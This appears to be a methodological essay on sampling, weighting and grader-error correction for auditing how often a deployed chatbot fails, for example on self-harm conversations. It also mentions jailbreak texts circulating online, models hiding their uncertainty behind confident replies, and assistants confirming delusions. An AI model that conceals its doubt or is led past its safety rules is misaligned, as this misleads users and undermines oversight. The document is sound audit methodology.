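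Equal allocation narrows the 95% interval for health and relationships from 69–167 per 100,000 to 90–133. It makes almost no difference for part A as a whole, where the interval is about 14 to 26 either way. The best split for the overall rate samples each stratum in proportion to its size times the square root of its failure rate. Here that means about 54,000 conversations on health and relationships and 146,000 others, which narrows the overall interval only to about 14.5 to 25.5. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also found modest gains from optimal over proportional allocation when estimating the average score of some 26,000 student essays. An auditor who wants only the overall rate can therefore use proportional allocation. Unequal allocation is worthwhile when the auditor needs a separate figure for a small group or is screening for rare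 failures.

Unequal weights also make some wrong verdicts affect the estimate more than others. In the equal design, wrongly marking one ordinary conversation as a failure adds 450 failures to the estimated weekly total, while the same mistake in the health stratum adds 50. If a second person can recheck only some of the verdicts, they should start with the ordinary conversations.

Samples that draw from groups at different rates are easy to misread. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) studied sales chats from a log of 59,316 conversations, of which 319 had led to a confirmed sale. The sample contained 25 chats with a sale and 35 without. This is a sensible design for comparing the two groups, but chats with a sale make up 42% of the sample and only about half a percent of the log. According to *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level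 Semantics* (2026), a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of groups "estimates no well-defined quantity".

*RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well models understand people from their past conversations, avoids the danger by separating two strata. It computes every rate that describes the traffic from 1,227 messages drawn without regard to content. It uses another 373 messages, chosen because they call for memory of earlier conversations, only for comparisons.

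The log already records country, product and date, but grouping by subject requires a classifier to label all 50 million conversations first. The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. If it puts a chat about depression under "everything else", the estimate remains sound as long as the chat keeps the weight of the stratum it came from. Moving the chat to the health stratum after reading it would be a mistake, because its weight would change from 450 to 50. *RealCompanion* avoids this by storing the group each message came from and never recalculating it.

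### Working out the weights

When selection has several steps, a conversation's chance of selection is the product of the chances at each step, and its weight is one divided by that product. If the auditor picks one user in 100 and then two of that user's 20 conversations, each of the 20 has a chance of 1/100 × 2/20, or one in 1,000, so the two selected each have a weight of 1,000. If the user has only two conversations, the auditor takes both, and each has a weight of 100.

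The company may have carried out one of the sampling steps itself. Suppose it kept one in ten of part A's conversations in the log from Monday to Thursday and, to save storage, one in 20 from Friday to Sunday. If the auditor draws one in 25 from this log, the weights are 250 for the first four days and 500 for the last three. An auditor who did not know about the change would use 250 throughout. This error affects counts more than rates. With the weekday and weekend rates above, the estimated failure rate would fall only from 20 to 19.6 per 100,000, but the estimated number of failures would fall from 10,000 to about 8,200.

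A simple way to check the weights in a sample is to add them up. The total should be about the number of conversations in the population sampled, but here the wrong weights add up to about 42 million instead of 50 million. Chatterji and colleagues had a source table with a changing sampling rate, so they used known totals to correct their weights and make each day's sample reflect the number of messages sent that day. A daily correction does not restore the balance between long and short conversations within a day, which requires a separate weight.

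Weights cannot correct for the absence of conversations that had no chance of selection. The study of sales chats included chats without a sale only if the user had sent at least eight messages, so its sample contains no information about shorter chats without a sale. Weights of this kind also correct only for choices that the auditor or the company made with known chances. Nobody set the chance that a user would opt out, so weights for nonresponse depend on assumptions about the users who did.

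### Several conversations from one user

Auditors sometimes sample users and read several conversations from each, for instance to see whether someone is becoming dependent on the assistant. Those conversations tend to resemble each other, which makes the simple interval too narrow. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance, the square of the typical scatter in an estimate:

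design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation,

where *m* is the number of conversations read per user. The correlation is 0 if one user's conversations are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if either all of a user's conversations fail or none do. For a rare failure it has a convenient meaning. A correlation of 0.05 means that if one of a user's conversations failed, another has about a 5% chance of failing, compared with 0.02% for conversations in general.

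Suppose the 200,000 conversations come from 20,000 users with ten each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, so the sample carries as much information as about 138,000 independent conversations. The scatter grows by a factor of the square root of 1.45, or about 20%, and the range of 14 to 26 per 100,000 becomes roughly 12 to 28. With 50 conversations from each of 4,000 users, the design effect is 3.45 and the range is about 8 to 32. It is therefore usually better to read fewer conversations per user from more users when the auditor has the choice.

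The formula assumes that every user contributes about the same number of conversations, which is rarely true of chat logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users have a single conversation, while 837 have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 users with one conversation each and 1,000 users with 100 each, the average is about two per user, which gives a design effect of only 1.05. But half of the conversations come from users with 100 each, so *m* should be averaged over conversations instead of users. That makes *m* 50.5 and the design effect about 3.5.

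Conversations can also be similar when they come from different users. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a comparison of online discussions among people and among AI agents, found that accounting for repeated accounts raised the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by about 30%, while accounting for posts in the same thread raised it by about 60%. In chat logs, the equivalent of a thread is a prompt that circulates online. For example, a well-known text for getting round a model's safety rules may produce the same failure for hundreds of unconnected users.

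Messages within a conversation are related too. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined 11,639 pairs of successive messages. For measures that accumulate over a conversation, such as a running score, these pairs carried only as much information as about 435 independent pairs. The loss of information was only about a tenth for measures of change from one message to the next. The data came from five users, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

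Auditors can estimate the uncertainty without guessing the correlation. A computer draws whole users from the sample at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the failure rate, and does this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty, including the effect of clustering. In *RAW*, allowing for repeated users made one standard error 6.55 times as large. That standard error was for the effect of refusals on whether users kept chatting, and clustering could have a much smaller effect on a plain failure rate.

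### A draw that someone else can repeat

A computer's random choices depend on a starting number called the *seed*. The same program, seed and list of conversations produce the same sample, so a second auditor who has all three can check that the first did not replace awkward conversations with harmless ones. The seed must be fixed before anyone sees results, or an auditor could try 20 seeds and keep the sample with the fewest failures. *RAW* derives each seed from the name of the model and dataset, which leaves little room to pick a favorable seed. For part A, a regulator could supply the seed after the company has fixed the list.

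The list is harder to preserve than the seed. If a user deletes a chat between the two draws, every later entry moves up a place and the same seed selects different conversations. To prevent this, the auditor can save a dated copy of all the conversation identifiers, without any text. Alternatively, the auditor can combine each identifier with the seed, scramble the result into a large number and select the conversation if that number is divisible by 250. Deleting one conversation then doesn't change whether any other is selected.

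A second auditor also needs the rules in writing. For part A, the protocol would list the unit, the dates and time zone, every exclusion, the strata and their sizes, the number drawn from each, the random seed and the program version. Much of this can be made public. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a chatbot's answers, releases scrambled case identifiers, sampling weights and numerical results for its 180 conversations, but none of their text.

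A dated protocol lets readers see what changed in a plan and when. Williams and colleagues registered their failure categories and measurement window before GPT-5.4 came out. They later revised their predictions but kept the categories and the window, and they made these revisions before looking at the real failure rates. After seeing those rates, they found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The error had favoured their method, and they published the results from before and after the correction.

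## Measuring failures that are rare

The 200,000 conversations from part A contained 40 failures, enough to put the rate between 14 and 27 per 100,000. Many failures that worry auditors are rarer. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, a sample of this size would contain about two failures, and roughly one sample in seven would contain none.

### What a count of zero means

Suppose a failure's true rate is *p* and the auditor reads *n* conversations. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an auditor who finds no failures in *n* conversations can set a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate. Sheahan and Carroll, who graded about 100,000 replies from each model, note that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

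| Conversations read, with no failures | Upper limit, per 100,000 | Failures a week that part A could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 150 |

Drug companies use this rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that it also works for subgroups, with *n* as the subgroup's size. If 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations came from Kenya, the limit for Kenya would be 150 per 100,000, which is too high to be reassuring. The guide also warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. An auditor should therefore label the figure as a limit and report it separately from measured rates. Meta's *Prevalence metric*, which explains how the company estimates views of content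 that breaks its rules, gives only an upper limit for the rarest violations.

Estimating a failure rate takes many more conversations than ruling out a high rate. A count typically varies by about its square root, so an estimate that is good to within about 20% needs around 100 failures. If failures occur in 1 per 100,000 conversations, that means reading about 10 million conversations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples for an event this rare, which would yield about ten failures and a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000.

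### Screening first, then reading both groups

*Two-phase sampling* gets a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading. A cheap classifier, the screen, first sorts all the conversations into flagged and unflagged. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group and reads it carefully. Finally, the auditor scales up the failures found in each group to the size of that group:

estimated failures = *N*₁ × (*x*₁/*n*₁) + *N*₀ × (*x*₀/*n*₀).

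*N* is the number of conversations in a group, *n* the number read and *x* the number of failures found. The subscript 1 stands for the flagged group and 0 for the unflagged group. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* explains that the method can save money in disease surveys when an accurate test costs much more than a rough one.

In an invented example, a screen flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations.

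| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 820 to 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 | 5 to 1,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 101 | | 1,198 | about 940 to 2,130 |

The estimated rate is about 120 per 100,000. Dividing the sum of the failures' weights by the sum of all weights gives the same answer. *Psychiatric morbidity among resident doctors in a tertiary hospital in Nigeria* uses this form of the estimator, with true cases in place of failures.

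The single unflagged failure contributes about four fifths of the variance. If the auditor had found two such failures, the estimate would have been 1,396, and with none it would have been 1,000. Even if the unflagged group contains 198 failures, a random sample of 5,000 conversations from it will miss all of them 37% of the time. The upper limit from the 3/*n* rule would then be 594 failures in that group.

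Unflagged conversations have a high weight, so one wrong verdict could also produce the whole figure of 198. A second person should therefore check every failure found among them.

Some surveys skip the unflagged group. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, a review of studies that screened schoolchildren, found that some examined only the children flagged at the first stage and assumed that none of the others had the condition. If the screen missed anyone, those studies' estimates were too low. In the invented example, ignoring the unflagged group would leave out 17% of the estimated failures. It would also make the interval much narrower, because that group is the main source of uncertainty.

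The rule for dividing a sample between strata makes each stratum's share proportional to its size times the square root of its failure rate. Here that gives about 1,100 flagged and 4,900 unflagged conversations, close to the split in the example. Most of the reading therefore goes to unflagged conversations, even though nearly all the failures turn up in the flagged group. The design still saves a lot of work, because a simple random sample would need about 25,000 conversations to give an equally precise estimate.

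An auditor whose screen produces a score can give each conversation its own chance of selection, with higher chances for higher scores. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the ideal chances without already knowing the verdicts. As with strata based on a classifier, an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

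### A screen applied to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (January 2026), screened conversations and graded only those that passed. The researchers drew 1,499,397 random conversations from one week of Claude.ai's consumer traffic. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233 on scales from none to severe.

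A conversation has severe *reality distortion potential* if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The study found this in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the total. With a count that large, chance would move the figure by only about 6% either way.

The screen's misses affect the figure more. To measure them, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screen discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the larger model graded as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it missed the same share of severe cases in ordinary traffic, the severe rate would be 0.076% divided by 0.883, or about 0.086%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the estimate would rise from 76,000 severe cases a day to about 86,000.

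The true correction could be smaller, because the screen discarded mild cases more often than moderate and severe ones. It could also be larger. The screen discarded 78% of the rated conversations but nearly 93% of the ordinary ones, so the miss rates in the two sets may differ. The check also could not detect cases that both models misread, because the researchers counted a miss only when the larger model recognised the case.

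A random sample of the discarded conversations would have avoided the first of these problems, but it would have needed to be large. If the screen missed 12% of the severe cases, the 1.39 million discarded conversations contained about 155 of them. A sample of 5,000 would probably have contained none, and even 50,000 would have contained only five or six.

The grading may matter more than the screen. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human labels on 50 conversations, using seven scales. The ratings matched the labels 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate harmless conversations from alarming ones, but the 0.076% figure depends on the line between moderate and severe, where an error of one level changes the count.

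### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

Stamatis and colleagues put much more human effort into a smaller sample. They drew 10,000 of Ash's conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They counted a failure when a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and received no crisis resources from either the chatbot or the product's separate safety classifier, which displays a banner.

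A language model graded every conversation four times. Two psychologists read each conversation that the model flagged often enough and the safety classifier missed, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
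| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the threshold for December because the September setting produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. They probably missed few failures as a result, since all three September failures had at least three flags and the 318 conversations with one or two flags contained no failures.

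Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 15 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 44. The paper gives more prominence to 0.38%, the failure rate among the 800 flagged conversations. That percentage depends on the grader, because a more cautious one would flag more harmless conversations and lower it without any change in what users experienced.

To learn about the unflagged conversations, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample included the six confirmed cases of risk mentioned earlier, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in all six. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on failures is 0.5% of all conversations, or 500 per 100,000. This is over 30 times the rate found through the flags, so the random sample does little to confirm that the rate is low.

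The result is even less informative about users at risk. The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining evidence on side effects, recommends it only for samples of more than 30 cases. An exact calculation for six successes in six cases gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. A chatbot that failed 39% of users at risk would still handle six in a row correctly about 5% of the time.

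The grader had also flagged all six, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues therefore divided the three failures they found by 100% and by 54%, which gave a total of between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the grader flags failures as often as it flags other conversations involving risk. It may flag them less often, because a remark about self-harm that is too indirect for the chatbot to recognise may also be too indirect for the grader. The six cases can't test this assumption, since the chatbot responded properly in all of them.

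### Why the grader's raw count is too high

Sensitivity matters less than false alarms when failures are rare. The *specificity* of a grader is the share of failure-free conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is θ, then

raw rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Suppose that part A's true rate is 20 per 100,000 and that a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 200,000 conversations, the grader flags 36 of the 40 failures and wrongly flags about 200 other conversations. The raw rate is 118 per 100,000, almost six times the true rate.

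*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader in this example, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 1%. The grader overstates the rate of any rarer failure, which includes most of the failures in a safety audit.

An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for θ:

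θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the figures above, this is (0.00118 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 20 per 100,000. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model-graded results, along with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the sensitivity, the specificity and the raw rate.

For rare failures, the correction requires knowing the specificity with implausible precision. If the auditor believed the specificity was 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 76 per 100,000. At 99.88%, the corrected rate would be negative. Measuring the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require human labels for nearly 400,000 failure-free conversations, and the corrected rate would still be uncertain by about ±11 per 100,000.

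The grader in the example has an unreliable corrected rate even though its *J*, the usual measure of a grader's quality, is an excellent 0.9. *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises reporting it because dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error. That is good advice for common outcomes, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, but a high *J* does not ensure that the corrected rate is reliable when failures are rare.

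Comparisons between models can also go wrong if the auditor measures the grader's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Fiedler compared two models on multiple-choice biology questions, and one grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When error rates were shared between models, one comparison in the study gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

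The same thing can happen in a safety audit. Suppose a new model also fails 20 times per 100,000 but writes more clearly, so the grader's false alarms fall from 0.10% to 0.08%. An auditor who corrects the new model's rate using the old specificity would get −2 per 100,000, and would probably report that the failure had disappeared.

### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the grader's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels every conversation, and people label a small random subset. The auditor measures how much the grader overstates the rate in that subset and subtracts that amount from the grader's overall rate. If the grader flags 12% of all conversations and 13% of the subset, and people flag 10% of the subset, the estimate is 12% − (13% − 10%) = 9%.

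A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the grader's rates in the full set and the subset. That part shrinks as the grader's verdicts agree less with the human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, and that for yes-or-no outcomes PPI++ does as well as any method can under the paper's assumptions.

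The gain can be considerable for common failures. If a failure occurs in 20% of conversations and the grader is right 90% of the time whether or not the failure is present, PPI++ gives an estimate about as precise as one from twice as many human labels alone. For rare failures, the gain is close to zero. The table applies the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues to the earlier grader, assuming 200,000 machine-graded conversations, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 and time for people to read 2,000 conversations. The last row uses the two-phase estimator instead.

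| Method | What people read | Typical scatter, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2,000 at random | 32 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with sensitivity already known | 2,000 at random | 79 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2,000 at random | 72 |
| PPI++ | 2,000 at random | 29 |
| Two-phase sampling | All 236 flagged and 1,764 unflagged | 11 |

Two of the methods do worse than ignoring the grader, because its false alarms vary more than the failures do. Two-phase sampling does better because people read all the flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would include only two or three flagged ones. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who assume that the choice of conversations for human labelling doesn't depend on the grader's verdict, whereas an auditor can use the verdicts to make that choice.

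Even a scatter of 11 is large relative to a rate of 20. Nearly all of it comes from the unflagged group, where the grader missed four failures among almost 200,000 conversations. Reading 10,000 unflagged conversations instead of 1,764 would reduce the scatter to between 5 and 6.

Another approach uses what the auditor already knows about the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets limits on the grader's error rates and finds the failure rate that best fits the data within those limits. It reports the largest gains when human labels are scarce, though the method introduces a small bias. For rare failures, the limits would have to be very tight. Knowing that the grader raises false alarms in at most 1% of conversations doesn't help when it flags only 0.118% of them, because every flag could still be false.

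People's labels also contain mistakes, whatever the method. The clinicians in the Ash audit agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%, which is high for such a difficult judgement. But the 3% on which they disagreed is far larger than the failure rate they were trying to measure. An auditor should publish how many conversations were flagged, read and confirmed in each group, so that readers can see how much the result depends on a few verdicts.

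### When sampling cannot find the failure

Some failures would stay hidden even if the auditor graded the whole log. *Who's in Charge?* reports a search of 1.5 million conversations for users who had adopted moral judgements from the assistant that conflicted with their own values. The search found none, which the 3/*n* rule would convert to an upper limit of 0.2 per 100,000. But the researchers had found no real examples on which to test the grader for this failure, so nobody knew whether it could recognise one. They also say that finding no cases does not mean there were none, since users may never return to the chat to express regret.

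*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. A simple way to test a grader is to write transcripts that contain the failure and see how many it flags. If the grader misses obvious cases, its count of zero is worthless, but passing the test does not prove that it would recognise subtler cases in real conversations.

A transcript may also lack evidence of a failure. If a model tells a user that it is sure of an answer when its private reasoning was full of doubt, the visible reply may look normal. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their predictions of real failure rates without letting the grader see the model's reasoning. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, while the average error across all categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

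A log contains only one of the answers the model might have given to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

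Making ten thousand attempts per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model compared with the altered one. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. A company could do the same with prompts from its own log to measure risks that have not yet led to a failure.

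The method still depends on having the right prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. If the log contains no prompt of the kind that triggers a failure, generating more answers won't reveal it, and the auditor needs a prepared test instead.

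## Users who opt out, delete or decline to share

Part B of the invented assistant's traffic contains 12 million conversations a week from users who opted out of training, 5 million temporary chats and 3 million deleted chats. The company knows some details about these users, such as their country and subscription. Those details may be enough to estimate the conversations' failure rate, depending on why the conversations are missing.

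### Why conversations are missing

Suppose a faulty disk destroys one conversation in 20, regardless of who wrote it or what it was about. The remaining conversations are still a random sample, so the loss makes the auditor's estimates somewhat less precise but doesn't bias them. Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random*.

Suppose older users opt out more often than younger ones, and the assistant fails older users more often, perhaps because they ask more about medicines. The failure rate in the log will then be too low. If the older users who opted out have the same failure rate as those who stayed, the auditor can correct the error by giving the remaining older users more weight. This case is usually called *missing at random*, which is misleading because the gaps are random only among users with the same known traits.

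The hardest case is when conversations are missing because of their content. For example, a user tells the assistant about suicidal thoughts, gets a bad answer and deletes the chat, while someone of the same age and country who got a good answer keeps theirs. The deleted conversations are *missing not at random*, and knowing the users' ages and countries does not help correct for their absence.

An auditor cannot tell from the log whether users were more likely to delete failed conversations. If deletion was unrelated to content, the 3 million deleted conversations would fail at part A's rate of 20 per 100,000 and contain 600 failures. If users deleted half of all failed conversations, the deleted ones would contain 10,000 failures, or 333 per 100,000. In both cases, the auditor sees the same 50 million conversations with 10,000 failures.

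Evidence from other kinds of data suggests that people's traits and the content of their data both affect whether they share it. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) found that older people were more likely to turn down a study that required logging in to their Amazon account. *Donate or Create?* (2025) asked people for real social media posts about a particular emotion, and they completed the study more often when the emotion was joy. People asked to invent posts dropped out at similar rates for every emotion. Reluctance only partly explains the difference, because some people said they had no post that fitted.

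In part B, opting out is probably less closely linked to the content of a conversation than temporary mode or deletion, because an opt-out covers everything a person writes, while users choose the other two for a single chat. Opting out also depends on knowing that the setting exists. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), most participants did not know that they could opt out of ChatGPT's use of their data for training, which was on by default. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes a business-planning chatbot that directly asked its users to opt in to research or opt out, and 18 of the 48 opted out. People who opt out through a hidden setting probably know a lot about privacy or technology, while a direct question leads more ordinary users to opt out.

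Even people who discuss sensitive topics may not use the settings. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) interviewed women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and only three had actively used the privacy and security settings. Four had used or considered incognito browsing, which hides a chat from other users of the same computer but does not stop the chatbot company from storing it. Part A therefore probably contains some conversations that users thought they had hidden.

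### Weighting by known traits

The simplest correction for nonresponse gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 conversations to measure how often a common failure occurs, such as leaving out a warning about a medicine. Younger users account for 800 of the conversations and older users for 200, but each group makes up half of the population.

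| Group | Conversations read | Failures | Failure rate | Weight | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 32 | 4% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 20 |
| Older | 200 | 18 | 9% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | | 65 |

The weighted rate is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%, compared with a raw rate of 5%. Each weight multiplies the number of conversations that a sampled conversation represents. If that number was 50,000 before weighting, it becomes 125,000 for an older user's conversation and 31,250 for a younger user's.

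The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on 200 conversations. A standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 1,562.5, or 640, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 640 conversations with equal weights. It is reasonable to accept that loss to remove an error of 1.5 percentage points. But if the sample had only 20 conversations from older users, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78. Auditors sometimes cap such large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

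Weighting assumes that the missing older users resemble the older users in the log. Suppose that all the younger users' conversations are readable and three quarters of the older users' conversations are missing, which would produce the 80–20 split. If the missing conversations fail 15% of the time instead of 9%, the true overall rate is 8.75%, and weighting has corrected less than half of the error. If they fail only 4% of the time, the true overall rate is about 4.6%, which is closer to the raw figure of 5% than to the weighted one.

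*Raking* extends the method to several traits when the auditor knows the totals for each trait but not for their combinations. Suppose the company reports that half of all conversations come from older users and that 60% come from the phone app, but not how many come from older users on the app. The auditor adjusts the weights to match the reported age split, then adjusts them again to match the split between the app and the website. The second adjustment shifts the age split slightly, so the auditor repeats both steps.

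For example, the 1,000 conversations might include 500 from younger app users, 300 from younger website users, 60 from older app users and 140 from older website users. Younger users make up 54.5% of the weighted sample after one round and 50.5% after two. After three rounds, their share is within 0.1 percentage points of the correct 50%.

Raking assumes that age and platform affect opting out separately. If older app users opt out far more often than these separate effects would suggest, they will still have too little weight after the totals match. The totals must also include both readable and unreadable conversations, so the auditor depends on the company's counts.

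When there are too many traits for raking, the auditor can use *response-probability weights*. The auditor fits a statistical model to the account records behind parts A and B to estimate the chance that a conversation with given traits is readable. The weight is one divided by that chance, as with sampling weights, except that here the chance is an estimate. If 90% of conversations from new free accounts are readable, each readable one gets a weight of 1.11, and if 25% of those from long-standing subscribers are readable, each readable one gets a weight of 4.

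The model has to include every trait that affects both whether auditors can read a conversation and whether it contains a failure. Auditors must also have some chance of reading every kind of conversation, but they can't read temporary chats. The best available substitute is the same users' ordinary chats, but these may differ from the temporary ones, because a person who switches to temporary mode for one question probably has a reason.

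### Modelling the decision to share

The *Heckman selection model* tries to correct for reasons that nobody recorded. It has one equation for whether a person shares their data and another for the outcome of interest:

sharing score = effect of known traits + *u*

outcome = effect of known traits + *e*.

A person shares if their score is above zero. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything the traits leave out, and the model allows them to be correlated. Among people who share, the expected outcome is then

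effect of known traits + *ρσλ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *u* and *e*, *σ* is the typical size of *e*, and *λ* is a number that is larger for people whose traits made them unlikely to share.

Someone who was unlikely to share but did anyway probably had a strong unrecorded reason. If such people have outcomes that are unusual for people with their traits, the unrecorded reasons must be related to the outcome, and the model uses that relationship to estimate the outcomes of people who did not share.

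The model makes the strong assumption that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, which nobody can check for people who shared nothing. It also works much better with a variable that affects sharing but not the outcome. Without one, *λ* is close to a simple combination of the same traits that predict the outcome, and the model can hardly separate their effects from that of *λ*.

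In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. The researchers used a Heckman model to adjust for differences between users who donated their chats and those who didn't. Their equation for donating included length of use, gender, age and whether the person was single, all of which also appear in their model of well-being. The correction therefore relies mainly on the assumption that the error terms in the two equations follow a joint bell curve.

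An auditor could create a suitable variable by offering a random half of users $5 for last month's conversations and the other half $20. The payment would affect who shares, but it could not change conversations that had already happened. Even then, the standard model is designed for continuous outcomes. A version exists for yes-or-no outcomes, but a sample with 40 failures contains very little information about *ρ*.

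### Who donates their conversations

In *data donation*, users export their own conversation histories and give them to researchers. About 21% of the people in the Character.AI survey donated, for an extra $20. After adjustment for the other traits, single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating compared with others. People who had used the site for longer, or who said they were more willing to tell chatbots personal things, were also more likely to donate.

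People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were people who used chatbots more intensively, measured by a combination of time spent and emotional attachment. One sentence in the paper's supplement says that donors used chatbots more intensively, but the regression table and its caption show the opposite.

A safety audit based on these donations could overstate some failures and understate others. Donors disclose more, and Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18% of the conversations high in self-disclosure, so the sample may contain too many conversations where the chatbot could give unsafe advice about self-harm. It also has too few of the most attached users, so it could understate failures involving dependence. Donors chose which chats to hand over and could remove sensitive passages, so the worst conversations may be missing even for people who donated.

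In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between people who shared data and people who did not. They were studying how often workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, get help from ChatGPT. They asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study for their Prolific work records. The 425 who uploaded the records had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations per day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who did not, and both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small.

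The two results are compatible because the studies compared different people. Everyone in the Prolific comparison had already donated their chats once. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study, only 767 finished it and donated, so most of those unwilling to share their chats had already dropped out. The second request was also for work records, which are usually less intimate than companion chatbot conversations. Sehgal and colleagues compared demographics and how much people used ChatGPT, whereas several differences on Character.AI concerned how people felt and what they were willing to disclose. An auditor should therefore not cite the Prolific result as evidence that people who donate chats are typical.

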